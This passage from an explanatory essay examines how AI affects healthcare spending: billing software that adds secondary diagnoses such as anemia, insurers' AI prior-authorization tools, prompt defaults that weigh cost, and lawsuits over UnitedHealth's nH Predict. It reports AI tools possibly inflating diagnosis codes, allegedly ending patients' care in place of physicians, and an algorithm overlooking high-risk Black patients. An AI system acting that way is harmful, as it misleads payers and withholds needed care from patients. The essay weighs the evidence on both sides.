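AI can also raise spending without adding care. Insurers usually pay hospitals more for patients with more serious conditions, and hospitals now use AI to write notes and choose billing codes. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer pays $20,000 for an operation, or $25,000 if the patient also has anemia. If software finds a low blood count in the record and adds anemia to the claim, the insurer pays $5,000 more for the same treatment. Insurers say AI is raising their payments in this way on a large scale.

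The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a national federation of insurers, estimated that more complex coding added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025, and said AI coding tools contributed to the increase. About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for care, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association found no matching change in treatment.

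The companies that sell the software reply that hospitals were already treating these conditions but failing to bill for them, and that the software corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association said the insurers' analysis lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

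The lack of change in treatment doesn't settle the dispute. Treatment should stay the same while the codes get more serious if hospitals are exaggerating how sick patients are, but also if patients were always this sick and hospitals have only started to record it properly. Independent doctors could distinguish the two by reviewing a sample of records and deciding whether each added diagnosis was real and affected the patient's care. Comparing hospitals that adopted the software with similar ones that did not would show how much of the change AI caused.

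PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that in another Blue Cross analysis, many maternity patients had a diagnosis that doctors typically treat with a blood transfusion, but never received a transfusion. The increase in that diagnosis added $22 million in a year. This evidence is more suggestive, but it isn't proof either, because a mild case might not need a transfusion.

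KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that in a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included deciding whether to approve care in advance. Such tools can block some of the extra tests that an AI plan recommends, but also care that the patient needs.

The formula would need another term to account for billing, because the cost gap is calculated from one Medicare price list for both sets of plans. The effects of recommended care and billing could also reinforce each other. The Blue Cross association notes that a single laboratory value can support a secondary diagnosis, so routine blood tests could give billing software more diagnoses to find, though no one has shown that this happens.

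### Who sets the default

The cost study found that a standing instruction in the prompt can cut the cost of recommended care by more than half. Whoever writes that instruction can therefore influence millions of decisions that doctors used to make one at a time. In a general essay on clinical AI that does not respond to the cost study, Bob Wachter warns against making either unlimited care for every individual or strict cost-effectiveness the default.

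The essay's title, "Healthcare's Alignment Problem: A Preexisting Condition", implies that this conflict is older than AI. Medical decisions rarely have one right answer, and doctors already weigh a patient's interests against cost, usually without saying so. To set an AI's default, someone would have to decide in advance how much weight to give cost, and that decision would apply to everyone.

If a system followed Wachter's proposal to show clinicians the tradeoffs, the options for the accountant with headaches might look like this:

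| Option | Recommended cost | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers, a headache diary and a return visit | $0 | Avoids false alarms | Could delay finding a rare cause |
| The same, plus five blood tests | $59 | Could reveal anemia or thyroid disease | An abnormal result may mean nothing |
| The same, plus blood tests and a neurologist | $199 | Adds a specialist's opinion | Costs most and may lead to a scan |

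This would give the doctor a real choice, but the first option could still act as a default. Someone has to decide which options to include and which to list first, and a busy doctor may simply take that one. Reading the options also takes time. The physicians who used GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial spent about two minutes longer on each case, which would add up to about 40 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients.

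Lawsuits against insurers show what patients fear from a default that favors low spending. Medicare Advantage plans are private and receive a fixed government payment for each member, so they gain when members use less care. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and their families are suing the company, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of physicians to predict when patients' rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. A similar suit accuses Humana of imposing a standard recovery time on patients who needed longer.

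These tools predict how long a patient will need care. They aren't LLMs that write care plans, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often an LLM would leave out necessary treatment. The cases do complicate the argument for changing how the system pays, because a fixed payment per patient, which removes the reward for unnecessary tests, also creates a reward for withholding useful care.

Cost can also distort a system that was not designed to deny care. Owens and Bettelheim mention earlier research on a hospital algorithm that was based on spending and could overlook high-risk Black patients who needed more care. If a group of patients has received too little care in the past, low spending makes them look healthier than they are. The algorithm's developers later worked with researchers to address the problem.

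Hospitals that buy a commercial system may not know how it weighs cost, and the developer can change that weighting in an update. By contrast, Utah's agreement with Nolla requires every party's written consent for any change to the approved proposal. The company must also label advertisements and disclose any sponsor whose product the system promotes.
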